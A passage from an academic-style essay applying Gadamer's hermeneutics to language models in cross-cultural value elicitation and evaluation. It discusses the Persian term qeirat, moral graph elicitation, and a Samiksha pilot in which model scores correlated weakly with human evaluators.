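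The comparison works for parts and wholes. But Gadamer's reader also corrects what she believed before she opened the book, and reading a sentence doesn't change what a model learned in training. Suppose a model defines qeirat as jealousy for an Iranian man, and he answers that there was no rival in the car crash. The model may drop that definition and describe his next example correctly. Within that conversation, his answer has corrected something like an expectation. But the model will probably start with jealousy again when the next person asks, unless someone has saved the correction or retrained the model.

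The person may change more lastingly. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. If so, the interview helped form the values it recorded, and GPT-4 supplied some of the words. Kommers and colleagues point out that people also change models, by choosing training data and rating answers, but this influence mostly passes through developers, who decide whose corrections to use.

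Others deny that models understand at all. According to *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026), Pinell uses Gadamer to argue that models haven't acquired natural language because they lack grounding in the world, genuine understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition. The lack of grounding seems the most serious for an interview about qeirat. An English researcher can remember how she felt when a stranger was rude to her mother, but a model has only what people have written about such moments. Listing "genuine understanding" as a separate requirement seems to assume what the argument is meant to prove.

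Models may have a kind of tradition. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) calls a model's training data a "distorted analogue" of the way history shapes Gadamer's interpreter. Past writing determines what the model predicts, and the groups that wrote the most have the most influence. A model trained mainly on English is therefore much like Hayashi's interpreter without a shared tradition.

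Researchers could partly test whether a model's expectations are open to revision by giving it one true correction, that qeirat doesn't require a rival, and one false one, that it means thrift. A good partner would accept the first and question the second, because thrift fits none of the man's examples. A model that accepted both would merely be deferring. Researchers could also check whether the true correction changed the model's account of English ideas of honour, as Taylor would expect of a good contrast. Pinell could still say that a model might pass without understanding anything.

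Elicitation can go ahead without settling this dispute as long as people check the model's work, because a participant who reads her card will notice if GPT-4 has misunderstood her. The dispute matters more when the people whose words a model interprets never see the result. In the Samiksha pilot, GPT-4o and an Indian model, Sarvam-M, scored the same answers as the human evaluators. The two models' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the human scores. The models gave nearly every answer high marks and often missed gaps, factual errors and faults specific to one language. They ranked the three chatbots in roughly the same order as people did, and newer models may judge better, but a correlation of 0.13 is too low to treat these scores as the community's judgment.

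### What local terms cost

Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slow and doesn't scale well, and they make no claim about people outside their workshops. The results would also be hard to combine. A participant from Kashmir said that images of women in hijabs might count as diverse in the West or in the rest of India, but not where she lived, because most people there are Muslim. To her, diversity meant also seeing Muslims without hijabs and women who weren't Muslim. Comparing the diversity of images across regions would require a single definition, and hers would not suit most regions.

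Samiksha's organisers kept four general criteria, so they can compare scores across languages, but those scores leave out what the organisations said about families. Moral graph elicitation is somewhere in between, since people choose the content of their cards but not the format.

The Samiksha pilot also tried a method that seems to avoid the choice. Evaluators compared two answers to a question, picked the better one without being told what to look for, and explained their preference aloud. This gives the percentage of comparisons each chatbot wins in each language without imposing a common standard, but the percentages may measure different things. If a chatbot wins 70 per cent of its comparisons in both Hindi and Malayalam, the Hindi speakers may like it because it is respectful towards elders, and the Malayalam speakers because it is brief. Survey averages have much the same problem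 when the questionnaire lacks measurement invariance.

The recordings would show the difference, but someone would have to listen to them and sort thousands of reasons into categories. Researchers could keep each group's own categories and ask bilinguals which ones correspond. Some categories would have no counterpart, and the researchers would have to leave those gaps in the comparison rather than average over them.

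A clinic in Kerala that wants a chatbot for Malayalam speakers can accept the gaps, since it needs only the Malayalam results. A company that offers one chatbot in eleven languages can't adopt every group's standards when they conflict. It has to decide how to weigh a complaint in Malayalam against praise in Hindi, and most of its users won't be able to read both.
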